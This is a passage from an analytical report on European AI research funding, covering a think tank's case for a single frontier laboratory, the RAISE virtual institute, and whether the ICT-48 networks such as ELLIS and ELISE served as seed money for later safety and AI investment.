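*Frontier AI initiative*, an analysis by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), made the same case, calling for a mission built around interpretability, robustness and human agency. The last two are close to ELSA's grand challenges. CFG found the early plans somewhat encouraging because they promised models that were "more reliable" as well as more capable. It also expected a non-profit to be under less pressure than a company to release models quickly.

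CFG also favours a single laboratory because some frontier research is sensitive, for instance when it reveals how a model could help to attack computer systems. CFG thinks such research is best done in-house under careful oversight. This exposes a weakness of the networks, since a consortium of 26 organisations in many countries would struggle to keep the work secret. A single laboratory can control who sees its results, and can give safety researchers access to a powerful model before release.

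Money could still be a problem because, according to CFG, the cost of developing a frontier model rises 3.5-fold every year. At that rate, the successor to a model that costs EUR 100 million today would cost more than EUR 1.2 billion in two years. EFAI's private funding of EUR 160 million a year would soon fall behind, although the public computing time would help. This may be why the laboratory wants to look for new types of AI instead of building larger versions of existing ones. New types of AI would need new safety methods, so employing safety researchers from the start would make sense.

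### RAISE, another virtual institute

The Commission still supports networks. RAISE, which it launched in Copenhagen, is a virtual institute for AI in science that will work as a distributed network, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. It will receive EUR 107 million from Horizon Europe, about as much as all the earlier networks received together. One part of it, "Science for AI", supports fundamental research on AI itself, and the Commission has opened a call for a pilot.

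RAISE is the closest successor to the networks of excellence in form, and perhaps the easiest place for their members to find new money. A researcher on robustness or privacy could reasonably apply for fundamental research funding. But its purpose is scientific discovery, so safety researchers would again have to compete with everyone else who works on AI.

### Were the networks seed money?

In 2020 CLAIRE's supporters described the ICT-48 grants as "seed funding", and there is a good case that they were right. The EUR 12 million that a whole network received was too little to build a permanent institute, but it could bring laboratories together and make them more attractive to bigger funders. ELLIS had 17 sites when it announced its first selection in December 2019, and now has 47. A German charity, the Hector Foundation, has since pledged EUR 100 million for an ELLIS institute in Tübingen,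 which has a research group on AI safety and alignment. ELLIOT, led by the former head of AI4Media, has a grant twice the size of an ICT-48 network's. On this view, the end of TAILOR and ELISE does not matter, because they were meant to strengthen a community that still exists.

The opposing view is that the community would have grown without the grants. ELLIS and CLAIRE were both founded in 2018, two years before the first grants began. ELLIS required each of its first 17 sites to have at least EUR 1.5 million a year for five years, and the sites had arranged this money before ELISE started. The total, more than EUR 127 million, was over ten times ELISE's grant. Tübingen was already one of Europe's main centres for machine learning when the Hector Foundation chose it. A critic could also point out that the EU funded no dedicated safety institute after ELSA and gave the network no permanent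 budget. In 2023, by contrast, the UK set up a government AI safety institute with its own staff.

Both sides can accept nearly all of these facts but disagree about what would have happened without the grants. The best evidence would come from the people who made the later investments. The Hector Foundation, for example, could say whether ELISE's work influenced its decision. Until someone asks, the case for seed money is reasonable for ELLIS as a whole, because its joint doctoral programme gave the sites something none could offer alone.

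The case is weaker for safety. ELLIOT, RAISE and EFAI are the much larger investments that supporters in 2020 hoped would follow the first grants, but their main purposes are to build models, speed up science and reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology.
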